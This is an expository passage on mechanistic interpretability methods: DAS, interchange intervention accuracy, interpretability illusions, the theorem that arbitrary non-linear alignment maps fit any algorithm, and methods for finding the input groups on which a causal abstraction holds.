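Makelov and colleagues found a real case while studying how a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". In an MLP layer that earlier work had shown to contribute almost nothing to the task, DAS found a direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names. An MLP layer passes its many internal activations through a matrix, and a large number of directions in those activations have no effect on the matrix's output. The researchers argue that similar false positives are likely in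 any MLP layer between two parts of a model that exchange the relevant information.

They don't reject DAS altogether. For the same task, they found a direction in the residual stream, the running set of activations to which every block adds its output, and confirmed its role with further experiments. They consider swaps there less prone to the illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute the word "illusion". They argue that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet its technical definition, so a test based on that definition would reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how the experiments trained and evaluated the subspaces. They still credit the examples with advancing the field.

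The difficulty arises partly because the same network has more than one valid description. The example above can also be described using the sum and the difference of the first two activations as axes. Both vary with $x$, but one contributes $+x$ to the output and the other $-x$, so they cancel. In this description, the swap changed a real variable with a real effect, without changing its counterpart. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent, but think it implausible that models contain such cancelling pairs in so many places.

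IIA is 100% under either description, so it can't show which one is right. The swap is good evidence that a researcher can control the output through that direction, but poor evidence that the network normally computes its output that way.

### Swaps that leave the normal range of activations

In the example of the dormant path, the swap sets the second activation to 2, although it is ordinarily 0 for every input. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied how common such abnormal states are. It compared a model's activations after an intervention with its ordinary ones, using the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For three popular methods, including Boundless DAS on the price task, this distance was larger than the distance between two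 sets of ordinary activations.

Some divergence is almost unavoidable. Suppose the ordinary activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal position of its rightmost point with the vertical position of its top point gives a point $1.41r$ from the centre, which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping individual coordinates eventually leaves the ordinary region for nearly every shape, except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. In the AND network, 24 of the 32 original swaps, including all six that fail, produce hidden-layer activations that no input produces. With the linear map that recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$, none of the swaps do.

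Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it lies in directions that make no difference to the computation under study. For example, the next layer's weights may ignore those directions. Or only the sign of a coordinate may matter, so a swap can replace a usual positive number with an unusual one without affecting the computation.

They call other divergences pernicious. In one of their examples, a small network detects class A by adding the values of three units, and the third is always zero on real inputs. An intervention meant to turn class B into class A succeeds, but for one input it does so entirely through the third unit. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that they had found the network's normal route to class A.

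The same state can also cause errors when the context changes. When Grant and colleagues added a context signal to this network, it still classified the altered input as class A if the signal was below 0.75. Above that, it switched to class C, whereas without the intervention the signal would have to exceed 1 to cause the switch. The error would not show up in a test set with only weak context signals. Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim, since one that doesn't affect the final output can still invalidate a claim about an individual unit.

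Their remedy is to add a penalty to the DAS loss. For each swap, the algorithm specifies which values the variables should have afterwards. The researcher collects ordinary inputs that have those values, averages their activations to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$, and penalises the swapped state $h'$ for being far from it:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h' - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(h', h_{\text{CL}})\right)$$

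The last term penalizes differences in direction between the swapped state and the target, and $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the Alpaca setting, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced the divergence without lowering IIA.

In a synthetic task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues replaced the ordinary DAS loss with a version of the penalty applied only to the coordinates that carried the variables. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA was nearly the same at 99.7% and 99.9%. The new loss gave higher scores when they fitted the alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across their runs, the amount of divergence in training accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes.

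The penalty discourages both harmless and harmful divergence, and even a small divergence may activate a dormant path. The evidence that the penalty improves transfer comes only from small synthetic tasks. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report how far their swaps move the activations, not counting directions that have no effect, and test the same swaps in varied contexts.

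## When the alignment map is too flexible

The linear map that raises the AND network's score from 81.25% to 100% is the inverse of its hidden weight matrix, so the new coordinates are the inputs themselves:

$$h = Wx, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.45 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad y = W^{-1}h = x$$

The 100% is a calculation from the published weights, not a figure from the 2022 paper.

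With this map, a swap takes $y_1$ from the source, keeps $y_2$ from the base, and multiplies by $W$ again. The result is the hidden layer that the network computes for the input combining the source's first value with the base's second. With base (False, True) and source (True, False), the network carries on exactly as if it had received (True, True). Each of the four inputs arises in eight of the 32 swaps, so the score equals the network's ordinary accuracy and adds nothing to a check of the four outputs.

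The algorithm keeps a copy of each input before combining them, and the hidden layer also keeps both inputs, along two different directions. One could argue from this that the map found the algorithm, but the map would also reach 100% on a network with random weights, because it cancels whatever the layer did.

### A second algorithm for the same network

With a slightly freer map, the AND network also scores 100% for an algorithm that compares the two inputs, although the network has no step that does this. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, $V$, which is True when the inputs differ. It outputs True when $V$ is False and the second input is True, which is correct for AND on all four input pairs.

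The map starts from the coordinates $y$ and exchanges two points. The hidden state for (True, True) moves from (1, 1) to (0, 1), and the state for (False, True) moves from (0, 1) to (1, 1). Every other point stays where it is. The first coordinate is now 1 exactly when the inputs differ, and the second is still $x_2$. With (False, True) as the base and (False, False) as the source, the swap combines the source's first coordinate, 0, with the base's second coordinate, 1. The point (0, 1) is now the label of the state for (True, True), so the network outputs True. The algorithm also outputs True, because $V$ is False on the source and the base's second input is True. All 16 swaps match in the same way.

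No linear map can do this. After a swap through a linear map, the number that the network compares with zero is a constant set by the base plus a weighted sum of the source's two inputs. For a fixed base, the results for the sources (True, True) and (False, False) therefore have the same sum as the results for (True, False) and (False, True). With (True, True) as the base, matching the algorithm requires the first two results to be above zero and the other two to be zero or below, which is impossible. The same is true with (False, True) as the base, so at least two swaps must fail. With the coordinates $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2$, exactly two fail.

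| Map allowed | Matches if $V$ copies the first input | Matches if $V$ records whether the inputs differ |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activations | 13 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Best linear map | 16 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Any invertible map | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

Only the linear maps separate the two hypotheses. Whole activations are too rigid to favour either one, and arbitrary maps fit both.

### The theorem

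Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the bottom row of this table is the general case. If the alignment map can be any invertible function of a layer, then every algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of every network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them one after another. Texts and digital images qualify.
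- Different inputs leave different activations in every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has this property, if its numbers have unlimited precision.
- In every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations makes the network rank that output first without a tie. In theory, a language model can have words that it never ranks first, but earlier research found that this is rare in practice.
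- The network is big enough for the algorithm. Its layers can hold the variables in the right order, one activation for each, with at least one activation to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

IIA would be 100% on every swap that uses values produced by real inputs, whether the swap changes one variable or several.

The AND network meets all five assumptions for an algorithm with a single intermediate variable. It doesn't meet the fourth assumption for the algorithm with both $V_1$ and $V_2$, because the two variables would take up the whole hidden layer.

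### How the proof works

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. For the AND network and a single variable $V$, the construction goes as follows:

1. The four inputs leave four different hidden states. Number them 1 to 4, in the order (True, True), (True, False), (False, True), (False, False).
2. Give state 1 the new coordinates (1, 1), state 2 the coordinates (2, 2), and so on. The first coordinate stands for $V$ and the second is the spare one. Either of them alone now identifies the whole input.
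3. A swap puts the source's number first and the base's number second, so base 1 and source 2 give (2, 1). Of the 16 possible combinations, four repeat the same number and are the original states. The other 12 don't yet correspond to any hidden state.
4. Each of the 12 identifies both inputs, so it also determines the algorithm's answer. Assign it to an unused hidden state from which the network gives that answer. If $V$ copies the first input, the answer for (2, 1) is True, so this combination can go to any unused state whose activations add up to more than 1, such as (0.9, 0.9).
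5. Assign all remaining points in any way that keeps the map invertible, then move on to the next layer.

If $V$ copies the first input, the combinations that need a True state are (2, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 3). If $V$ records whether the inputs differ, those combinations are (4, 1), (1, 3) and (4, 3). Switching between the hypotheses reassigns four combinations without changing the network.

With infinitely many inputs, the construction needs enough unused states. For step 2, a countable set of states leaves almost all real numbers free. For step 4, a network's output scores change continuously with its activations, so a whole region of hidden states gives each answer, and the unused ones never run out. A real computer stores activations with finite precision, so in practice the argument needs only a large finite number of unused states.

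The construction relies only on the network's states being distinct and on certain states leading to certain outputs. The map in effect contains a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, with an entry for every pair of inputs. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

Testing the spare coordinates wouldn't necessarily expose the lookup table. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* recommends intervening on the parts of a system that an abstraction leaves out, to check that they have no effect. Suppose the algorithm's variables are all in one layer and determine its output by themselves. Replacing the base's spare coordinates with the source's gives the same combination as replacing all the source's variables with the base's. The map already sends this combination to a state that gives the base's answer, so the spare coordinates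 appear to have no effect.

### Learned maps on small networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps by gradient descent. They began with hierarchical equality, the task of deciding whether two comparisons agree, and a network with three hidden layers of 16 activations that was over 99% accurate. They compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activations as they are, and a search adds one activation at a time to the part that gets swapped. The linear map is the kind of orthogonal matrix that DAS uses. The non-linear map is a reversible network, or RevNet, which splits the activations into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and updates each in turn:

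$$a' = a + F(b), \qquad b' = b + G(a')$$

$F$ and $G$ are small neural networks and can be highly non-linear, but the step is easy to undo. Subtracting $G(a')$ from $b'$ recovers $b$, and subtracting $F(b)$ from $a'$ then recovers $a$. The researchers stacked ten such steps, trained each map on 1.28 million swaps, and tested it on 10,000 others.

The linear maps gave the same pattern as the original DAS study, with much lower scores for the stored comparisons in the third layer. Someone using these maps would conclude that the network keeps the comparisons in its early layers. With the reversible networks, the scores were close to 100% in every layer, so they could not be used to tell the layers apart.

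The reversible networks failed on a third algorithm, which stores the first object itself and makes all comparisons later. IIA stayed near 50%, which is chance, although the theorem guarantees a perfect map if its assumptions hold. To check whether the network had lost the information, the researchers tested 1.28 million random inputs. No two produced the same hidden state, and ten repetitions gave the same result. But the states were very close together. In the third layer, the smallest distance between states with the same output was about 0.0003, compared with 0.09 for states with different outputs.

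A map for this algorithm has to separate states that the network has placed close together. When trained on 1,000 swaps, the reversible network managed this and scored over 99% on those same swaps. When trained on the full set, it didn't exceed 55% even on the training data. Probably a perfect map exists but is too complicated for a reversible network of this size.

The maps also worked on untrained networks. With the most complex reversible networks as maps, IIA for the algorithm that stores both comparisons was over 80% on the first layer of a randomly initialised network. As training went on, simpler maps reached higher scores too.

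The most direct test used networks trained to follow a known algorithm. The task has six objects in three pairs, and the answer is True if the first and second pairs both match or the second and third pairs both match. One algorithm computes these two conditions and joins them with "or". The other checks whether the second pair matches and whether at least one of the other two does, then joins the results with "and". Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to make one network follow the first algorithm and another follow the second, then fitted alignment maps for both algorithms to each network.

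| Network trained to follow | Map | IIA for its own algorithm | IIA for the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two conditions joined by "or" | Linear | about 100% | about 75% |
| Two conditions joined by "or" | Reversible network | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Second pair checked separately | Linear | about 100% | about 65% |
| Second pair checked separately | Reversible network | 100% | 100% |

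The figures for linear maps are for the second layer, where the researchers had installed the algorithm. IIA identified the right algorithm in both networks with a linear map, but could not when the map was a reversible network.

### Language models that cannot do the task

The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, which have published checkpoints from throughout their training. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model should continue a sentence such as "Ana and Ben found a key, and Ben gave it to" with "Ana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. It picks the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. Sutter and colleagues swapped half of the coordinates in the middle layer and trained each map on two passes through a million swaps.

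Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn this task, but reversible networks reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of all four sizes. The two smallest models scored lower after full training than with random weights. The researchers suggest that activations in small models bunch together late in training, which makes the necessary information harder for a map to extract.

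The theorem doesn't cover random models, because they break its last assumption. But a wrong answer without an intervention guarantees that the intervention will fail only if the base and source are the same input, which is rare in a large data set. Every other pair gives a new combination, which a flexible enough map can send to a state that produces the right answer.

The largest model's score at each checkpoint depended on the alignment map. The model began to solve the task around training step 3,000. With an eight-layer reversible network as the map, the score was almost 100% at every checkpoint, including the first, when the model's weights were random. A four-layer network did nearly as well but dipped at step 1,000. Networks with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training, and the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

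In these experiments, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When the test set used new names instead, even the complex maps failed on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. On the fully trained model, the reversible network still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well. This is the study's clearest difference between a trained and an untrained network. A map fitted to a random model probably learned to produce particular names, which did not help with new ones.

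### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest response is to stay with linear maps, to which the theorem doesn't apply. Linear maps distinguished the two installed algorithms, and they can score low even after a thorough search. When Dalton looked for the carry in column addition, the learned rotations did badly on held-out pairs and scored only 3.1% and 9.4% on the pairs used to choose among them, where a method that could fit anything would have done better.

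The restriction to linear maps assumes that networks store variables linearly, and some don't. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as an order of magnitude. The same symbol in two positions therefore lay along a single line, and no linear map can separate the positions. The paper adds that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. That is a reason to try linear maps first, but it is weak evidence that such variables don't exist, since most researchers have searched only with linear maps.

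Sutter and colleagues point out that a method which assumes linear storage can't test whether storage is linear. They were inclined to trust the linear results on Pythia because the scores followed the model's accuracy, but said they could not justify this intuition formally. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have been doing part of the task.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) shows that linear maps can produce false matches too. Its example is a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" from the number of the subject. The researchers add one neuron that is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything. Suppose the direction that controls the verb is −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural, and the intervention swaps values along the diagonal between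 the neuron and this direction. With "the man" as base and "the woman" as source, the swap raises both values by 1. The verb's value goes from −0.5 to +0.5, and "is" becomes "are". This makes the diagonal look like a variable through which gender determines the number of the verb.

This resembles the dormant-path example of Makelov and colleagues, except that the model uses the direction for the verb all the time, so a search for abnormal use of dormant directions could miss the problem. The map adds a connection between two directions that are unrelated in the model. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They found such features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

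Ordinary accuracy would expose the problem in the gender example, because the model writes "is" after "the woman" when nobody intervenes, but a test made only of pairs that change the output would not reveal it. Spurious connections are harder to identify in less artificial cases. The definition requires the two directions to be causally independent, which the researchers acknowledge is difficult to define for a deep network. They offer conditions they believe are generally sufficient.

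### Other limits on the map

Another restriction limits how far a map can stretch a layer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations through linear maps that never lengthen a vector. If an invertible map from a layer to itself and its inverse both meet this condition, the map must preserve every length, so only rotations and reflections remain. For the AND network, this rules out the inverse-weight map and brings the best score back down to 87.5%. But ruling out the map for its geometry doesn't show that it misdescribes the network.

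In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) assume a correct match between blocks of coordinates and the variables of an algorithm, and ask which further changes of coordinates are certain to preserve it. They find that the match survives any invertible change within a block, however non-linear, followed by a reordering in which each variable keeps its own coordinates. Every other change breaks at least one possible match.

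Their example of a harmful change is close to the map that made the AND network seem to compare its inputs. It replaces the pair $(x_1, x_2)$ with $(x_1 \oplus x_2,\; x_2)$, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same. Setting $x_1$ to 0 is a simple intervention in the old coordinates, but in the new ones it means copying the second coordinate into the first, so the inserted value depends on the current state. Recovering $x_1$ also takes both new coordinates.

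The result suggests that there is no need to prohibit non-linearity itself. A non-linear change of coordinates within a block is harmless, while mixing two blocks can change what each of them means. The result doesn't identify the right blocks, which is the job of an alignment search. Some mixing is also harmless. In a four-bit example from Zaghw and colleagues, a change adds the same bit from the second block to both bits of the first. The variable for the first block depends only on whether its two bits differ, so the addition cancels out.

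### Weighing accuracy against complexity

A researcher could allow complex maps but penalize them, preferring an algorithm that fits well with a simple map to one that needs a complex map. This would have worked on Pythia. The random model needed a reversible network with several layers to score near 100%, whereas the trained model needed only one layer, and a linear map came close. A graph of IIA against map complexity would have shown this difference, which was not visible in a single score.

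The difficulty is deciding how much accuracy to deduct for an extra layer. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a complex classifier can memorise the answers instead of reading them from the network. They proposed measuring the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, or counting the information needed to describe the probe together with its errors. According to Sutter and colleagues, that debate was never settled.

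How strongly we prefer simple maps can decide which algorithm we favour. The researchers compared two algorithms on a network that had ordinary training on the task with six objects, where nobody knew the right algorithm. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks the second pair separately scored higher, especially in later layers, where the other came close to 50%. With single-layer reversible networks as maps, the algorithm that joins two conditions with "or" did better. It scored almost 100% even when the map's internal layers had only four units, while its rival never reached 100% in the second layer at any size. The researchers hypothesise that the network first stored the two conditions simply and later in a non-linear form.

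### New inputs and controls

The failure on unseen names makes it attractive to require that alignment maps generalise. The failure is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. In practice, the training data may therefore rule out maps that the definition allows.

How much a test on new inputs rules out depends on how they differ from the old ones. The maps for random Pythia models passed a test with new sentences but failed one with new names. On the six-object task, the objects were random vectors, so almost every test input was new, yet the maps for the wrong algorithm still scored close to 100%. An ordinary held-out test set is too weak to detect an overly flexible map. The new inputs need to differ in something irrelevant to the algorithm, such as which names fill the pattern ABAB or ABBA.

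The random Pythia model serves as a control for the trained one. When the training and test names overlapped, both models scored close to 100% with a reversible network, so the trained model's score was no evidence about what it had learned. With the new names, only the trained model passed, so its score did provide some evidence.

A control has to match the step where the researcher had freedom to choose. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests an algorithm for indirect object identification in GPT-2 by assigning its variables to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. For the intermediate variable, IIA was 64.5% in the unmodified model and 93% after training meant to concentrate the behaviour in fewer parts. Randomly chosen connections scored 1% to 4%, which is good evidence that the choice of heads matters. The same control would be too lenient for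 a learned map, because nobody fitted anything to the random connections. A comparable control would train a new map on them with the same data and number of attempts.

A well-matched control can show that a kind of map is flexible enough to produce the score by itself, which is a reason to reject that kind of map. If the control scores low, the map relied on something in the trained network, but that might be a parasite feature.

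### Limiting maps by what an explanation is for

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it refutes causal abstraction. They compare it to an earlier argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that implementation is trivial if running a program only requires some mapping from physical states to the program's states. A common reply was to require the parts of the system to have the same causal relations as the parts of the program. The theorem shows that this isn't enough if the mapping can be arbitrary.

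They respond by separating implementation from explanation. They accept that a network implements every algorithm for which some map works, because anyone with such a map can set the algorithm's variables inside the network and get the predicted outputs. But people usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after more training, and a lookup table for a fixed set of inputs can't do that.

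They illustrate this with a circuit for hierarchical equality that stores two values: whether the first pair matches, and the final answer. It doesn't store whether the second pair matches, but one can recover that by checking whether the two stored values agree. With a suitable map, the circuit therefore implements the usual algorithm, which compares each pair and then compares the results. But setting the first comparison to True is awkward, because one has to fix the first stored value and also rewire the second so that it depends only on the last two objects.

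Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces, then sees arrows for the first time. If the child has a general way of judging whether a pair matches and feeds the result into the same final step, the usual algorithm predicts success with arrows. If the algorithm fits only through a contrived map, we have little reason to expect arrows to produce the right internal values. Geiger and colleagues therefore favour maps that follow how the system itself works. They cite 2025 research by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

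This gives a reason to restrict maps without assuming that information is generally stored linearly. It also explains why the answer could differ between tasks, or between brains and artificial networks. But researchers can't yet apply it as a rule before running the experiment, because they have to test maps on new cases to find out which ones predict well.

The paper also overstates how hard the contrived maps were to find. It reports that multi-layer reversible networks could not learn them, which is true for the algorithm that stores the first object. But the same kind of map reached 100% on random language models and on networks trained to follow a different algorithm, so we can't rely on contrived maps being hard to learn as a safeguard.

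The map for the random Pythia model fails when judged by prediction, because it doesn't work for new names. The map for the AND network can't be judged this way, because the network has only four possible inputs and its ordinary outputs already cover them. For the six-object networks, all the test vectors came from the same range as the training vectors, so nobody knows whether the map for the wrong algorithm would fail on objects of another kind.

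## Finding the inputs on which the match fails

Suppose a researcher runs every swap between 1,000 inputs and gets an IIA of 50%. Very different patterns of failure could give this score:

| Pattern | Largest group in which every swap matches |
|---|---|
| Swaps match within one large group and fail everywhere else | about 707 inputs |
| The inputs form two equal groups, and swaps match within each group but never between them | 500 inputs |
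| Each swap has an independent 50% chance of matching | 8 or 9 inputs |

The algorithm describes the network perfectly on most inputs if they form one large perfect group, meaning a group within which every intervention succeeds. If the failures are random, small perfect groups still appear by chance, but the algorithm doesn't describe the network even on those. A group containing a share $g$ of the inputs accounts for $g^2$ of the ordered pairs, so if IIA is $q$, a perfect group can contain at most a share $\sqrt{q}$ of the inputs.

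Two equal groups could mean either that the algorithm lacks a variable that distinguishes them or that the swapped part does nothing. In the 2020 study of BERT and negation, the algorithm's variable had two values, each shared by half of the 2,678 examples. If swapping had no effect on BERT, every swap between examples with the same value would still match, which would give two perfect groups of 1,339. Geiger and colleagues therefore accepted only groups that contained both values. Their largest group, with 98 examples, used only 13 of the 69 hyponyms (more specific words, as "elm" is to "tree") in the data, which suggests that the group reflected meaning rather than chance.

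### Linking inputs whose swaps match

That study treated each example as a point and linked two points if the swaps between them matched. Geiger and colleagues also looked for the largest perfect group in 2021, but a single failed swap is enough to exclude an input from such a group. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Puyin, Tan and colleagues (2026) relaxed this requirement and added a way to predict which group a new input belongs to. Their method works as follows:

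1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find an alignment, for example with DAS. The method is most useful when the score is well above chance but far from perfect.
3. Run the swaps between every two inputs in both directions. Link the two inputs if every swap matches.
4. Search for a large group with at least 98% of the possible links between its members. Remove it and search again among the remaining inputs.
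5. Train a classifier to predict an input's group, either from a description of the input or from the network's activations.

In the AND network, (False, False) is linked to each of the other three inputs and there are no other links, so the largest perfect group has only two inputs. Half of the possible links are present (three of six), although IIA is 81.25%. The share of links is lower because a failure in either direction removes a link. In general, if a share $d$ of the links is present, IIA on pairs of different inputs is between $d$ and $(1+d)/2$.

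Finding the largest group exactly is impractical for large sets of inputs, so the search in step 4 is approximate. It starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links and repeatedly adds whichever input keeps the share of links highest. It stops when every possible addition would bring the share below 98%, and keeps the largest group found. The threshold applies to the group as a whole, so individual members can still fit badly. A group of 99 perfectly linked inputs could gain a member with no links and still have exactly 98% of its possible links.

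### A missing variable in a logic task

The first test used GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, which the researchers trained to evaluate "($a$ and $b$) or $c$". Each letter stands for a comparison between two of six tokens, such as whether they differ. The model was right 99.7% of the time. The researchers began with an algorithm whose only variable was the final answer. Using DAS, they found a nearly perfect match at the end of the prompt and a weaker one, with an IIA of about 78%, at an earlier location.

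At the earlier location, "$a$ and $b$" was False for most inputs in the largest group and True for most inputs in the other. When it is False, the answer depends only on $c$, so a location that stores $c$ looks as if it stores the answer.

The 78% is close to what this explanation predicts. If the location holds only $c$, a swap inserts the source's $c$ and leaves the base's "$a$ and $b$" in place. The network then disagrees with the algorithm only if the source's $c$ is False and the two inputs differ on "$a$ and $b$". When each comparison is True half the time, independently of the others, this happens with probability

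$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{3}{16},$$

so IIA should be 81.25%, by coincidence the same as for the AND network.

Puyin and colleagues then added "$a$ and $b$" to the algorithm as a variable. Using DAS, they found a nearly perfect match for it at one location and a partial match at an earlier one. When they grouped the inputs at the earlier location, $a$ was always False in the main group, so they concluded that $a$ was the next missing variable.

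Some groups give weaker evidence than others. When "$a$ and $b$" is True, the answer is always True, so no swap within that group should change it. Similarly, when $a$ is False, "$a$ and $b$" is always False, so no swap within that group should change its value. Success within these groups doesn't show that the location holds anything. The evidence for $c$ comes from the group where the answer varies with $c$. The evidence for $a$ is stronger because a separate search with DAS also found $a$ at that location.

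### Entities in the middle of a list

For the second test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", then answered a question such as "Who filled the cup?" The proposed algorithm finds the position of the relevant statement in the list, then looks up the answer there. The researchers swapped the whole activation vector at the last token of the prompt, in layer 15. For 512 prompts, this takes 261,632 swaps, one for each ordered pair of different prompts.

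Only 24% of the possible links were present. The well-matched group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements or the last one, and the other group consisted mostly of questions about the six in between. When the researchers sorted prompts by this rule alone, IIA within the well-matched group was 90%, and 81% of the possible links were present. If questions about all ten positions are equally common, the rule places 40% of prompts in the well-matched group.

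A classifier that used the model's activations did better, with an IIA of 98% and 97% of the links. Its inputs came from a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Position in the list explains much of the difference between the groups, but the activations contain further information about which prompts will match.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had already found this difference between the edges and the middle by plotting the results for each position. They also studied how the model retrieves answers when position is unreliable. Consider this pair:

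- **Base:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Source:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

Without a swap, the answer is "tea". If the swapped activations hold the position of the correct statement, they now point to the second statement, and the model should answer "jam". If they hold the name in the question, the model should look up Ann in the base and answer "ale". If they hold a pointer to the answer itself, the model should answer "pie".

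With 20 statements, position alone determined the result near the start and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of results, and many of the remaining answers came from nearby statements. There, the model relied more on the name in the question and the direct pointer. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

### Languages that match only themselves

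The third test examined how Llama-3.1-8B recalls a city's language. The researchers used a variant of DAS that looks for a subspace in which a swap changes the city's language but not its country, continent, time zone or coordinates. IIA was 14.3% on held-out data. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which uses other pairs, ordinary DAS averaged 63% for the same variable and model.

About 10% of the possible links were present. The search found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. Cities with other languages formed a leftover group with a very low IIA. A classifier based on the model's activations predicted an input's group with 90% accuracy.

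According to Puyin and colleagues, the subspace separates a few major languages without representing language in general. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the swap rarely changes the language the model gives. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, so a part of the network with no effect would score 100% within the English group. It would fail on swaps between languages, as this subspace mostly did. It would also link exactly those cities that share a language, so counting such pairs would show how much of the 10% this explains.

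### Different algorithms for different inputs

Another algorithm may match the network on inputs where the first one fails. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, studied GPT-2 small after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. In the first four layers, they could swap each number separately. By layer 11, the model had computed the total. In between, no partial sum matched perfectly, although the sum of the first two numbers matched better than the sum of either other pair. They attribute this advantage to the model processing text from left to right, so it can't use the third number while processing the second.

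A combined algorithm divides the inputs among several candidate algorithms. For example, it could start a sum by adding the first two numbers when the first number is at most 3, and by adding the last two when the first number is from 4 to 6. For each input, only the assigned algorithm's variables are active, and the others are empty. Inputs that fit none of the candidates go to a trivial algorithm whose only variable is the final answer. It matches the network perfectly but doesn't show how the network computes the answer.

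This creates a trade-off between match and coverage, the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial algorithm. Assigning every input to the trivial algorithm gives a 100% match but no coverage, while assigning every input to one non-trivial algorithm gives full coverage and a match equal to that algorithm's ordinary IIA.

To find intermediate options, the researchers choose a minimum IIA. They give the link between two inputs a weight of 1 if the swaps match in both directions, 0.5 if they match in one, and 0 if they match in neither. For each algorithm, the search starts with the inputs that have the most links and adds others as long as the average weight stays above the minimum. The researchers assign the largest group to its algorithm and repeat the search on the remaining inputs. In an example with eight inputs, an algorithm scores 29% on all of them. With a minimum of 40%, the search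 keeps five inputs, on which the algorithm scores 45%.

In the comparisons Pîslar and colleagues describe for a logic task with 64 possible inputs, no single algorithm covered more than about half of the inputs with a perfect match. One combination of two algorithms covered 75%, and another 88%. When the researchers lowered the required match to 80%, every single algorithm and every combination covered all the inputs. The addition task showed the same general pattern, and combinations helped most when the required match was between 90% and 100%.

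These figures count inputs, but the score tests pairs of inputs within the same group. If the source belongs to a different group from the base, the variable that the swap needs is empty, and the combined algorithm makes no prediction. A single algorithm that covers 32 of the 64 inputs covers 25% of all ordered pairs. If neither algorithm in a combination can cover more than 32 inputs, a combination that covers 48 inputs accounts for at most

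$$\frac{32^2 + 16^2}{64^2} = 31\%$$

of the pairs, and one that covers 56 accounts for at most 39%. Dividing the inputs therefore improves the description of swaps much less than the coverage figures suggest.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoided this limitation by letting several mechanisms affect the same answer. Their algorithm gives each statement $i$ in the list a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbb{1}[i=i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbb{1}[i=i_R]$$

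The first term is a bell curve centred on the position $i_P$ that the swap supplies, with a width $\sigma$ that depends on the position. The other terms raise the scores of two statements: $i_L$, which contains the name from the source's question, and $i_R$, which contains the source's answer. The weights $w$ set the strength of each mechanism.

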